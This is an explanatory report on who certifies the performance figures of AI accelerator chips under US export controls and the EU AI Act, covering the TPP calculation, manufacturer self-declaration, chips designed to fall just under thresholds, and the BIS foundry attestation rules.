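# Who should certify the performance figures of AI chips

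## Chip performance figures and why someone has to vouch for them

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, chiefly multiplying large grids of numbers called matrices. SIA (2025), the trade association of the US semiconductor industry, lists uses for these chips from language processing to autonomous systems. Two well-known models, NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's Instinct MI325X, each perform roughly a thousand trillion multiplications and additions a second. Manufacturers publish such figures in datasheets so that customers can compare products. Since October 2022 the figures have also had legal consequences, because the United States decides which chips may go to China, and on what terms, largely by how powerful they are.

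The US measures a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, sets its thresholds in TPP. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the higher of two control tiers. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a threshold at 21,000. Exporters can get case-by-case review, instead of a presumed refusal, for sales to China of chips below that threshold, subject to a cap on memory bandwidth and other conditions.

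Regulators also add up the performance of many chips. An exporter who wants that case-by-case review must report how much TPP has gone to China and show that it is no more than half of what American customers received of the same product. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, applies a total to whole data centres. Exporters now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that rents out large amounts of computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12,000,000 TPP in total, according to a law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 758 H200s. These totals are calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the figure for one chip, so any error in that figure is multiplied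 too.

A third use for performance figures would be in a chip registry, an official record of AI chips with their specifications, owners and locations. Such a registry is so far mostly a proposal. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers moved more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Chip Security Act, a bill that Congress was still negotiating in November 2026, would make exporters secure their chips against diversion. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a clause that offers "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one way to do this. An inventory helps only if it states each chip's performance correctly, because otherwise a powerful chip can be recorded as a weak one.

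### The TPP formula, worked for two chips

BIS defines TPP in technical notes to export classification 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on the US control list. The full text appears in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over every processing unit on the chip

MacTOPS stands for trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and matrix multiplication consists almost entirely of these steps. By convention, the industry counts the multiplication and the addition as separate operations, so 2 × MacTOPS usually matches the datasheet rate, which makers give in TOPS or TFLOPS (trillions of operations per second).

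Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. The formula includes it because a chip can often do twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so without a correction its rating would depend on which rate someone quoted. In BIS's example, a chip reaches the 4,800 threshold with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16. If the results differ between number formats, the highest one counts. BIS also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic silicon. A small chip with a TPP of only 1,600 is therefore still in the upper tier if its density reaches 5.92.

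NVIDIA (2023) lists the H200 at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with the footnote "With sparsity". Sparsity here applies to networks in which two of every four values are zero. The chip skips the zeros and processes the matrix in half the time, so NVIDIA doubles the advertised rate, although the hardware does no more arithmetic per second. The dense rate, for a chip that processes every number, is half of 1,979, or 989.5. Multiplying that by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of 15,832. The 8-bit rate gives the same result (3,958, halved, times 8). The fastest 64-bit rate gives only 67 × 64 = 4,288, so the chip's TPP remains 15,832.

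AMD prints both rates for the MI325X side by side, 1,307.4 dense and 2,614.9 sparse.

| | H200 | MI325X |
|---|---|---|
| Dense 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | 989.5 | 1,307.4 |
| Sparse 16-bit rate (trillions per second) | 1,979 | 2,614.9 |
| TPP, from the dense rate | 15,832 | 20,918 |
| Result if the sparse rate counted | 31,664 | 41,838 |
| Margin below the 21,000 limit | 24.6% | 0.4% |

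BIS specifies in the same technical notes that the dense values count for a chip that handles both sparse and dense matrices. If the sparse values counted, the H200 would exceed the 21,000 limit by half.

So misreading a footnote can double or halve a chip's calculated performance. An official who copied 1,979 from NVIDIA's datasheet would exclude the H200 from a policy that BIS wrote with the H200 as its leading example. Another who was used to halving NVIDIA's numbers, and did the same to AMD's dense figure, would give the MI325X a TPP of 10,459. Copying the 1,979 figure would also cut the allowance at the data-centre threshold from about 758 H200s to 379. Companies differ in which rates they quote, so no rule of thumb is safe. Qualcomm (2025), another chip designer, usually quotes dense rates and describes them as "the true hardware performance" of the processor.

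### Peak, task speed and physical facts

TPP is based on a theoretical peak, which engineers calculate from the chip's design. The MI325X has 304 compute units and a top clock speed of 2,100 MHz. Each unit does 2,048 16-bit operations per clock cycle, a figure from AMD's (2024) slides on the MI300X, an earlier chip with the same architecture. Multiplying the three gives 1,307.4 trillion operations per second, which matches the datasheet.

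Evidence for a peak therefore has to come from the chip's design and settings, which show how many units are active, how much each does in a cycle and how fast the clock can run. A speed test normally gives a figure below the peak, because chips under heavy load run hot and slow their clocks. A reading equivalent to 22,000 TPP would prove that a chip exceeds the 21,000 limit, but a chip that reads 18,000 might still exceed it. A top clock of 2,109 MHz instead of 2,100 would put the MI325X over the limit. BIS asks for the "maximum value theoretically possible" and then assumes this is the highest rate the manufacturer claims in its own literature, so in practice the evidence is often a brochure.

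Chips with the same TPP can run a real task at different speeds. NVIDIA's older H100 has the same 16-bit peak as the H200, and so the same TPP, but by NVIDIA's figures it has less memory (80 gigabytes against 141) and less memory bandwidth (3.35 terabytes per second against 4.8). NVIDIA claims that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, 1.9 times as fast. According to the small print, the H100 handled 8 requests at a time in that comparison and the H200 handled 32. The H200's larger memory makes the larger batch possible, so the comparison may well be fair, but a different batch size, model or software version would have produced a different multiple. To support a claim about task speed, someone has to run the task on a real chip and record the conditions in enough detail for others to repeat the run, though even a perfect record would not establish the chip's TPP.

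The area of a chip's silicon die and the number of transistors on it are physical facts that do not depend on software or workload. Someone with the right equipment can open a package and measure the die. There are too many transistors to count directly, so BIS allows two methods. One multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit in a square millimetre, which may overshoot the true count considerably. The other, for close cases, uses standard design tools to estimate the number from the GDS file, the layout that a designer gives to the foundry (the company that manufactures the chip). A foundry has the file and knows its own process, so it is well placed to vouch for a transistor count, but it may not know how many operations per second the finished chip will do. Performance density requires both kinds of evidence because it divides a calculated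 peak by a measured area.

### Who can give assurance, and of what

People who work in product testing classify assurance by the checker's relation to the product. First-party assurance comes from the maker or seller, usually as a self-declaration such as a datasheet. Second-party assurance comes from the buyer or someone acting for the buyer. Third-party assurance comes from a body that neither makes, sells nor buys the product. BIS follows this usage in its January 2026 rule, which contrasts independent laboratories with in-house testing and asks that the laboratories be "free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers". By this standard, a foundry that attests to a customer's chip is not a third party, whatever its reputation, because it made the chip and earned money from it.

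Testing, certification and accreditation are separate acts, though people often confuse them. A laboratory tests an H200 by running it and recording the result. In certification, a named party examines the evidence and states in writing that the product meets a requirement, such as a TPP below 21,000. Accreditation is an outside body's formal recognition that a laboratory is competent and impartial. An accurate test can still be used to support a bad certificate, for example if it measured task speed when the requirement was for peak performance. Accreditation also covers only particular kinds of testing, so a laboratory accredited for electrical safety may be the wrong one to test matrix arithmetic.

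In BIS's January 2026 rule, exporters "certify" their figures and laboratories issue a "certification" of the same figures, so the rule uses the same word for a self-declaration and a third-party statement. BIS lists qualifications for the laboratory, including expertise and having no financial stake, but does not ask for accreditation.

### Why the seller's word may not be enough

A chip seller has reasons to want a high performance figure and reasons to want a low one. Sellers advertise high figures when they launch products. When AMD introduced the MI325X in October 2024, it advertised 1.3 times the H200's peak theoretical performance at 16 and 8 bits, in a release carried by AIwire (2024). For the later MI350 series, AMD promotes gains of up to 77 and 93 percent in peak 8-bit performance over the previous generation, with sparsity, in *Boost AI and HPC Performance in the Data Center*.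 An export threshold gives the seller a reason to want a lower figure, because a chip rated below the threshold can be sold to a larger market.

AMD has reason to report a high performance figure for the MI325X to attract buyers, and a low one to stay under the BIS limit of 21,000. The 1.3-fold lead over the H200 that AMD advertised also puts the chip within 0.4 percent of that limit, while the H200 is a quarter below it. There is no sign that AMD misstated its figure. It published the figure some fifteen months before BIS set the limit, and BIS named the MI325X as an example of a chip that qualifies. It seems likelier that BIS fitted the limit to the chips. Designers of later chips, however, already know the limit.

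Marketing provides some check on the figures companies give BIS. If a company told customers one dense figure and BIS a lower one, the contradiction would be in print, and BIS takes advantage of this by relying on the highest published claim. The safeguard is weaker when a company designs a chip for its own data centres or for a single customer, because it then has little reason to publish a datasheet. It also doesn't catch a maker who limits the clock speed or disables some units for the export model, truthfully advertises the reduced figure, and leaves a way to undo the change.

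Buyers are less help than usual in checking chip performance figures. In most markets, customers want accurate information about a product and will complain if it falls short, which makes second-party checks cheap and fairly reliable. But a customer who wants a chip that the rules would keep from it benefits when the licence application understates the chip's performance, and it will not complain to BIS if the hardware turns out better than described. The seller gains from the same error, and the government that set the threshold loses but is not part of the transaction.

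How much trust a certified performance figure deserves depends partly on whether the certifier can see the design files, the finished chip, or only the datasheet. It also depends on who chooses and pays the certifier, and on what the certifier would gain if the figure were too high or too low. Finally, it depends on who checks the certifier's work and what power they have to act if it certifies a false figure.

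## Manufacturers declare their own figures: export classification and training-compute reports

The company that designed a chip usually certifies its performance. Under US export law, exporters decide which entry on the control list covers their product, normally relying on figures the manufacturer calculated. In the European Union, AI developers similarly calculate how much computation they used to train their models, with the peak rate of their chips as one input.

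### From CTP to APP to TPP

In August 1991, the US began rating computers for export by their calculated peak performance. Its first measure, composite theoretical performance (CTP), was expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second. According to a notice in the Federal Register (1994), the US treated a machine as a supercomputer if its CTP was at least 195 million operations per second, a threshold it raised that year.

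Over time, CTP came to score ordinary processors too high compared with vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers and mattered more for national security. The formula also became hard to apply. Exporters sometimes needed proprietary design details, and even experts disagreed about the right answer, as BIS admits in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). CTP also gave credit for arithmetic on short numbers, which BIS (2006) thought inflated the ratings.

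The US and Japan proposed that the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, adopt a replacement called adjusted peak performance (APP). BIS adopted it in April 2006 with *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). To calculate APP, an exporter multiplies each processor's clock speed by the number of 64-bit additions and multiplications it completes per cycle. The exporter then multiplies by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other, and adds up the results for all the processors. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT). A processor in the Cray XT3, a supercomputer of the time, ran at 2.6 GHz and completed two operations per cycle, so a machine with 4,096 of them had an APP of about 6.4 WT.

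A chip that cannot do 64-bit arithmetic has an adjusted peak performance (APP) of zero, however fast it is at the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that AI mostly needs. Total processing performance (TPP), which grew out of the chip controls of October 2022, brought those shorter operations back into the count.

For all three measures, the manufacturer or exporter does the calculation. A committee of industry and government members developed the APP formula and drafted the guide. It wanted a rating that was easy to complete, independent of software and open to government audit. Exporters can usually calculate APP from public sales literature, without running a benchmark. The guide's example for the Cray X1E, a vector supercomputer, starts from a rate of 18 billion operations per second taken from Cray's data sheet. BIS requires companies applying for a licence to export a controlled computer to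 enter its APP on the form.

The APP rules already relied on brochures, as the rules for AI chips do now. Exporters had to calculate each processor's rate at its "maximum value theoretically possible". They also had to assume that a computer could perform operations simultaneously if the manufacturer said it could "in a manual or brochure".

BIS still relies on manufacturers' brochures in the notes to 3A090, the entry for AI chips, and now relies on them for more. In 2006 it used the brochure to determine whether certain operations ran in parallel, but the exporter still calculated the rate from the clock and the design. For an AI chip, BIS takes the rate from what the manufacturer claims "in annual or brochure", apparently a misprint of the earlier wording. Probably only the designer would know if a brochure gave a figure below the theoretical maximum.

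### AMD's export figures as a specimen

AMD (2026) publishes APP values for its EPYC server processors in a document dated April 2026. The document has about 145 entries, from 0.0557 WT for two older models to 5.391 WT for the EPYC 9965. These are general-purpose processors, so the document does not give TPP values for AI chips such as the MI325X. Each entry gives a part number, a model name and an APP, but not the clock speed or operations per cycle, which a reader would have to look up elsewhere to check the APP.

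AMD "makes no representation or warranty as to the accuracy or reliability" of the calculations and warns that firmware upgrades, among other changes, may make them wrong. Intel offers similar figures for its processors, calculated from its datasheets, and also declines to guarantee them.

One of AMD's tables does seem to be wrong. In the list for the EPYC 7002 series, the 7262, which has eight cores, has an APP of 1.0291. The 7742, a 64-core processor of the same generation, has only 0.5146. The 7742 has a top clock speed of 3.4 GHz and each core completes 16 operations per cycle, so its APP should be:

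64 cores × 3.4 GHz × 16 operations × 0.3 ÷ 1,000 = 1.0445 WT

AMD prints that number beside the 7302, which has 16 cores. Someone probably sorted the models and the values in different orders. The mistake may never have affected an export, but an exporter who copied the entry for the 7742 would have declared half that processor's real performance. The disclaimer limits what AMD owes to such an exporter, but AMD and anyone else who exports the processors must still classify them correctly.

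### Asking BIS, and the penalties for a false figure

A company that is "not sure" how the rules apply to its product may ask for a formal classification, under BIS's *Assistance available from BIS for determining licensing and other requirements*. This is optional for an ordinary chip. The company must recommend a classification, explain the technical basis for it, and attach brochures, specifications or papers detailed enough for BIS to judge. One request can cover up to six products. BIS has 14 days to answer, according to its *Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*.

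Formal classification does not require a sample of the chip or a test, so BIS reviews the company's own documents. This review can correct a misreading of the rules, such as using the sparse rate where BIS requires the dense one, but it is unlikely to uncover a peak figure that was wrong in the brochure.

The law allows heavy penalties. A company violates the rules if it makes a false statement to BIS, or if it exports without a licence that the correct classification would have required. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a $500 million order of chips, the civil limit would be $1 billion. BIS can also bar the company from exporting, which would probably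 hurt a large chip designer more than any fine.

### Chips built to sit just under a threshold

A manufacturer can also avoid export controls honestly, by designing a chip to fall just below the threshold. The October 2022 version of 3A090 covered only chips that combined high arithmetic performance with fast links to other chips. The threshold for the links was 600 gigabytes per second, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). NVIDIA's A100 reached that speed exactly. For China, NVIDIA made the A800, with slower links and the same arithmetic rate, and later the H800, a similarly modified H100.

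A year later, BIS removed the condition on link speed from 3A090 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). This brought the A800 and H800 under control, and NVIDIA then designed the H20, which has much less arithmetic performance.

| Chip for China | What NVIDIA reduced | Reduced value | Original chip | Limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 | Link speed | 400 GB/s | A100: 600 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
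| H800 | Link speed | 400 GB/s | H100: 900 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| H20 | Arithmetic rate | TPP of 2,368 | H100: 15,832 | TPP of 2,400 |

The H20's dense 16-bit rate is 148 trillion operations per second, which gives the TPP of 2,368. That is 1.3 percent below the threshold for the lower control tier at its performance density. A chip enters that tier at a lower TPP if its performance density reaches 3.2, but the H20's is about 2.9. The US government nevertheless imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

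These chips could qualify without anyone misstating a figure, which shows a weakness in the thresholds, since a chip can pass and still be very useful. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service. As with the MI325X, a slightly faster clock (1.4 percent in this case) would have put the H20 over its limit.

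### Limits in firmware and limits in silicon

It also matters how the manufacturer keeps a chip below a limit. The manufacturer can leave circuits out of the design, disable them permanently at the factory by burning out tiny fuses on the chip, or set the limit in firmware, the stored software that controls such things as the chip's clock speed and which units run. An inspector with the design files can confirm that a circuit is missing, and that absence is permanent. An update could change a firmware limit, so a laboratory test measures only how fast the chip runs with the version installed at the time.

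The manufacturer is usually best placed to lift such a limit, because it holds the cryptographic keys that a chip checks before it accepts new firmware. It can also lift one by mistake. In early 2021 NVIDIA sold a gaming card that detected cryptocurrency mining and slowed it to about half speed, so that miners would leave the cards for gamers. Within weeks NVIDIA released a test version of its driver, the software a computer uses to operate the card, that removed the limit on some systems. NVIDIA withdrew the driver, but users had already downloaded it. The limits on export chips may well be harder to remove than those on a gaming card, but a certifier who relies on them still has to trust the manufacturer to keep them in place.

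BIS has treated removable limits in different ways. In its 2006 APP guide, it covered computers that customers could pay the manufacturer to speed up. It advised exporters to rate these computers as shipped, provided that only the manufacturer or its agent could unlock the extra speed, and to recalculate after an upgrade. Exporters could also ignore spare processors that were hidden from the programmer. The 2022 limit on link speed was stricter. According to ArentFox Schiff's summary, it applied to chips that "have or are programmable to have" the restricted speed, so a manufacturer could not have avoided it by slowing the links with a reversible setting.

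In its present notes on TPP, BIS asks for the theoretical maximum, added up over all the processing units on the chip, but does not specify whether a unit that the manufacturer has switched off in firmware counts. Two careful certifiers could therefore honestly certify different TPPs for the same chip. One might include the unit because the hardware is there, and the other might leave it out because customers cannot use it.

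### Training compute under the EU AI Act

In the EU, a chip's peak rate helps determine which AI models fall under the strictest rules. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce any systemic risks. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines explain how to calculate the total. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked #27*.

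Developers may use any method that in their "best judgement" is accurate to within 30 percent. One of two methods that the European Commission (2025) describes starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the number of operations used in training, N the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak rate of one chip and U the average utilisation, meaning the share of the peak that the chips achieved. Suppose that a developer trains a model for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, at 40 percent utilisation:

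10,000 × 7,776,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

This is about three times the threshold. If the developer entered a quarter of the true peak, 247 trillion, the total would fall to 7.7 × 10^24 and the presumption would not apply to the model. Even with the full 30 percent margin added, the total would be just below 10^25.

The peak of 989 trillion is the H100's dense 16-bit rate, which the Commission uses in one of its own examples. Its instructions for the formula do not mention sparsity, so a developer who copied the sparse figure from NVIDIA's datasheet would double the total. A certified TPP would not be enough to determine H, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its bit length, while TPP gives less weight to shorter ones. For a model trained at 8 bits, H would be 1,979 trillion for the H100, but the chip's TPP would not change.

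A wrong peak does not always produce a wrong total. In the example, each chip achieved 396 trillion operations per second, which is 160 percent of the false peak of 247 trillion. No chip can exceed its true peak, so a developer who measured the achieved rate would notice the error. A developer who instead assumed a typical utilisation, as the Commission did when it used 50 percent in its examples, would miss it. A dishonest developer could falsify both numbers.

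### Whether anyone checks the peak figure

The European Commission expects developers to document their method and assumptions, but the guidelines do not provide for routine checks of the peak figure or independent tests of the chips. Erben and colleagues advise developers to take the peak from the hardware datasheet, which means relying on the manufacturer's own figure. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules by demanding information and by fining a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can therefore question a peak figure if it has reason to.

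Erben and colleagues suggest comparing the hardware estimate with one based on the model itself. For most language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text processed in training). A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 12.8 trillion tokens would need about 3.1 × 10^25 operations, the same as in the example above. This method does not use the chip's peak performance figure, so it provides an independent check on that figure.

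But the check is coarse. Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two, and Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible, so a fourfold understatement would pass. They also acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraud, because the developer supplies the information for both estimates. Direct verification would require giving the authorities or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

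They also recommend that developers calculate both estimates and report the harmonic mean, an average that lies closer to the smaller number. This would have caught the fourfold error if the developer had made it only in the hardware estimate, because the harmonic mean of 7.7 × 10^24 and 3.1 × 10^25 is 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The Commission did not adopt this recommendation in its guidelines, and developers may choose whichever method they like.

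Erben and colleagues also consider asking cloud companies how many chips a developer rented and for how long, which would be a good check on N and L. But to calculate the total computation, the regulator would probably multiply those numbers by the same peak performance figure from the same datasheet, so any error in that figure would remain.

This gap is not very serious for a model trained on H100s, because the H100's peak performance is widely known and an official can look it up in a minute. The gap matters more when a company trains on chips it designed and publishes no datasheet, since the company then declares both the chip's peak performance and the model's total training compute.

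### Arguments for and against self-declaration

The manufacturer knows more about the chip than anyone else. It chose the clock speed and the number of units, and it knows which circuits it has disabled and how. An outside certifier would have to ask it for most of this information. Self-declaration also takes little work. BIS estimates that a licence application takes about half an hour to complete, while independently certifying AMD's server processors alone would mean examining well over a hundred models, most of which are probably far from any limit that matters. A government can also punish the manufacturer or exporter for a false figure, since it is a known company with assets and staff.

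That last argument depends on how likely the government is to discover the falsehood. Suppose a company can make a sale only by understating a chip's performance, its profit on the sale is half the price, and the penalty is twice the price. The company would make money on average by lying if its chance of getting caught was below one in four. The threat of prison or an export ban makes the gamble much worse, and most large companies would presumably refuse it. But the chance of discovery may be low, since speed tests and customers are unlikely to expose an understated peak. Discovery would depend mainly on competitors who take the chip apart, employees who speak up and officials who happen to look closely.

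Liability does even less to prevent honest mistakes. AMD had nothing to gain from rating an eight-core processor twice as high as a 64-core one, but it still published the table. A second person with access to the specifications could easily have found the error by recalculating a few rows. Deliberate understatement is harder to catch this way, because the checker needs specifications that the company has not already adjusted to fit the declared figure. A foundry would struggle to catch it, since a customer who wants a restricted chip made can misstate its performance before the chip exists.

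## Vetted designers, foundries and packaging companies: the US rule of January 2025

A customer seems to have misled Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest foundry, in this way. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronic products apart and sells reports on them, opened an Ascend 910B, an AI accelerator from the Chinese company Huawei, and found a die made by TSMC. US rules had in effect barred TSMC from making advanced chips for Huawei since 2020. TSMC told the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching die. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and that it had sent TSMC a report to prove it.

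US officials told Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, put the number at almost three million. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, wrote of "millions of controlled Ascend logic dies" in a letter quoted by Tom's Hardware in August 2026 (*US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*).

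Reuters reported in April 2025 that a US investigation could cost TSMC $1 billion or more. The maximum civil penalty is twice the value of the transaction, so a fine of that size would require at least $500 million of unlicensed sales.

BIS responded in January 2025 by adding 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List of foreign parties that need a licence to receive US-controlled goods (WilmerHale, *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators*, 2025). That month it also issued a rule on whose statements about a customer's chip a foundry may accept.

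### What a foundry can see, and what a teardown adds

TSMC had Sophgo's layout file and its own records, so it knew which manufacturing process the die used, how large the die was and how many it had shipped. It did not need to know the finished chip's performance or who would end up with it.

BIS explains in the January 2025 rule why a foundry might not discover that a customer has misstated a chip's performance. The contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the customer's confidential design file, and even if the foundry is allowed to, it may struggle to judge performance from the file. If another company packages the chip, the foundry also doesn't see the finished product. A customer could order a die that looks modest and have a packaging company build it into something above the threshold.

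Since October 2023, BIS had required foundries to treat any order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a warning sign and investigate it, whatever performance the customer claimed. High-bandwidth memory, which most large AI accelerators use, consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor in the same package and supply it with data quickly. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could also exceed the performance threshold, so a customer could get a controlled chip without triggering the warning sign.

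TechInsights had none of TSMC's paperwork, but it connected the Ascend 910B to its manufacturer by examining a finished chip. An analyst who opens a package can measure the dies, photograph their circuits under a microscope and often recognise a foundry's process from the size and spacing of the features. This evidence does not depend on the order forms being accurate. TechInsights also took no part in the sale, and its customers want accurate reports.

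But the discovery came after the dies had shipped. Opening one chip does not reveal how many others exist, and photographs of its circuits do not directly give its TPP. A teardown is therefore better for exposing false statements about a chip's origin or size than for certifying its performance before export.

### The presumption and the three ways to overcome it

BIS now presumes that an advanced logic chip is controlled until someone it trusts attests otherwise. A chip is advanced if the foundry used a 16/14-nanometre or later process, or transistors that are not flat (most modern processes build them as raised fins). A foundry or packaging company that wants to export such a chip must assume that it is in the upper tier of 3A090 and that its designer intended it for data centres. Without the second assumption, a customer could claim that a smaller chip was for consumer products and so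 exempt.

The presumption binds only foundries and packaging companies. They can overcome it in three ways:

| Who attests | What they attest | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized designer | TPP and performance density | BIS has listed the designer, or it meets tests of location and reporting |
| Foundry | Transistor count of the finished package | The foundry did the packaging itself, outside China, Macau and other countries under a US arms embargo |
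| Approved packaging company | Transistor count of the finished package | BIS has listed the company, and it did the packaging |

A designer attests to the performance figures, and a datasheet is enough to support them. The foundry and the packaging company attest instead to the transistor count, because they can check it. BIS reasons that the foundry knows immediately which process it used and can establish the transistor count together with the packaging company.

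If no one can give an acceptable attestation, the foundry has to treat the chip as controlled and obtain any licence required for its destination. BIS expected the rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year.

The rule would probably have stopped the Sophgo orders. Sophgo is based in China, so its attestation would not have counted. Moolenaar's letter describes the exports as unpackaged dies, so TSMC could not have attested to the count of a finished package. TSMC would have needed a licence, and BIS could have asked what the dies were for.

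### The transistor limits

A foundry or approved packaging company can overcome the presumption by attesting that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS allows more in later years if the package contains no high-bandwidth memory:

| Year of export | Limit with high-bandwidth memory | Limit without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
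| 2028 | 30 billion | No higher limit stated |
| 2029 onwards | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The limit presumably rises because ordinary processors gain transistors with each generation. BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last through 2028, but it wrote "in 2027". Under a literal reading, a package with 33 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory would qualify in 2027, fail in 2028 and qualify again in 2029.

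The same note contains a worse error further down. As printed, it requires a foundry without a designer's attestation to presume that a chip is controlled if its count is *below* the limit. BIS wrote "exceeding" in its explanation of the rule, and the limits make sense only that way. BIS reissued the entry in February 2025 to correct a different mistake but did not fix this one. Most lawyers would read the note as BIS evidently intended, but companies have to certify their exports against the printed text.

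For a first estimate, a foundry can multiply die area by transistor density. Take an invented process that fits 100 million transistors in a square millimetre:

280 mm² × 100 million per mm² = 28 billion transistors

This die is under the limit, so the foundry needs no further evidence. A 340 mm² die has an estimated 34 billion transistors, which is too many in 2026 but acceptable in 2027 if the package has no high-bandwidth memory. The estimate can be too high, so a count from the layout file might give only 27 billion, and the larger die would then qualify in 2026 too.

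BIS adds up the transistors in all the advanced logic dies in a package. Two of the 280 mm² dies together have 56 billion transistors, almost twice the limit, although each die would qualify alone. Only a company that knows what is in the finished package can give that total, so BIS ties the attestation to the company that did the packaging.

### Transistor count as a stand-in for performance

BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the limit is an advanced AI chip. NVIDIA's own figures give some reason for doubt. It puts the A100, which it launched in 2020, at 54.2 billion transistors and the H100, from 2022, at 80 billion:

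| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| TPP | 4,992 | 15,832 |
| Transistors | 54.2 billion | 80 billion |
| TPP per billion transistors | 92 | 198 |
| TPP of a 30-billion-transistor chip at the same ratio | about 2,760 | about 5,940 |

At the A100's ratio of TPP to transistors, a chip at the limit would have little more than half the TPP of 4,800 that puts a chip in the upper tier. At the H100's ratio, its TPP would exceed 4,800 by almost a quarter. A data-centre chip with the H100's proportions would enter the upper tier at only about 8 billion transistors, because its performance density would be far above 5.92 and a TPP of 1,600 would be enough.

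The comparison is rough. Some parts of a chip, such as the circuits that connect it to memory, do not shrink in proportion to the rest, so a small H100 might do worse than the table implies. A designer could also do better by leaving out the H100's 64-bit arithmetic, which is meant for scientific work. Still, the H100 has more than twice the A100's TPP per transistor, mainly because more of the chip is devoted to low-precision matrix multiplication. If designers continue in this direction, chips under a fixed transistor limit will perform better each year, and BIS's limit is also set to rise. Withholding the increase from packages with high-bandwidth memory should help, since a fast processor with slow memory spends much of its time waiting for data.

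A chip that overcomes the presumption can still be controlled. If its TPP is 5,000, it belongs in the upper tier, and anyone who knows this and exports it without a required licence breaks the law. But the foundry has met BIS's requirements, so the chip may leave the factory without anyone except the designer having calculated its TPP.

The transistor count also flags chips that have little to do with AI accelerators, such as Apple's larger laptop processors, which have far more than 30 billion transistors. Apple can export them based on its own datasheet because it is an approved designer, whereas an unlisted company with a similar product would need authorized status or a licence.

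Still, an outsider can check a transistor count more easily than a peak performance figure. TechInsights or a government laboratory could buy the chip, measure the area of its dies, identify the process and multiply the area by that process's transistor density. A foundry that attested to 28 billion transistors for a package with 56 billion would face a real risk of being caught for as long as the chip was on sale.

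### Who is on the lists

BIS named 33 approved designers in January 2025, including NVIDIA, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm. The list also includes companies that design chips mainly for their own data centres, such as Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Less obvious names include Boeing, the defence companies Raytheon and BAE Systems, and Block, a payments company that designs chips for bitcoin mining. BIS's *Supplement No. 6 to Part 740* (2025) still listed the same 33 names in June 2025.

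The 24 approved packaging companies included specialists such as Amkor and ASE, and several foundries that do their own packaging, among them Samsung, Intel and TSMC. TSMC had unwittingly supplied Huawei, yet it became one of the companies whose attestations BIS accepts. Accepting them makes some sense because TSMC knows what it has put in a package even when it does not know what the customer will do with it.

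The End-User Review Committee, made up of officials from several US agencies, decides which companies are listed. For the first lists, BIS and the other agencies considered each company's export record, ownership, headquarters, history of buying advanced chips, and ability to prevent diversion. They vetted the packaging companies using published information and other information the government had. BIS does not mention testing any company's chips or comparing its past performance claims with the hardware.

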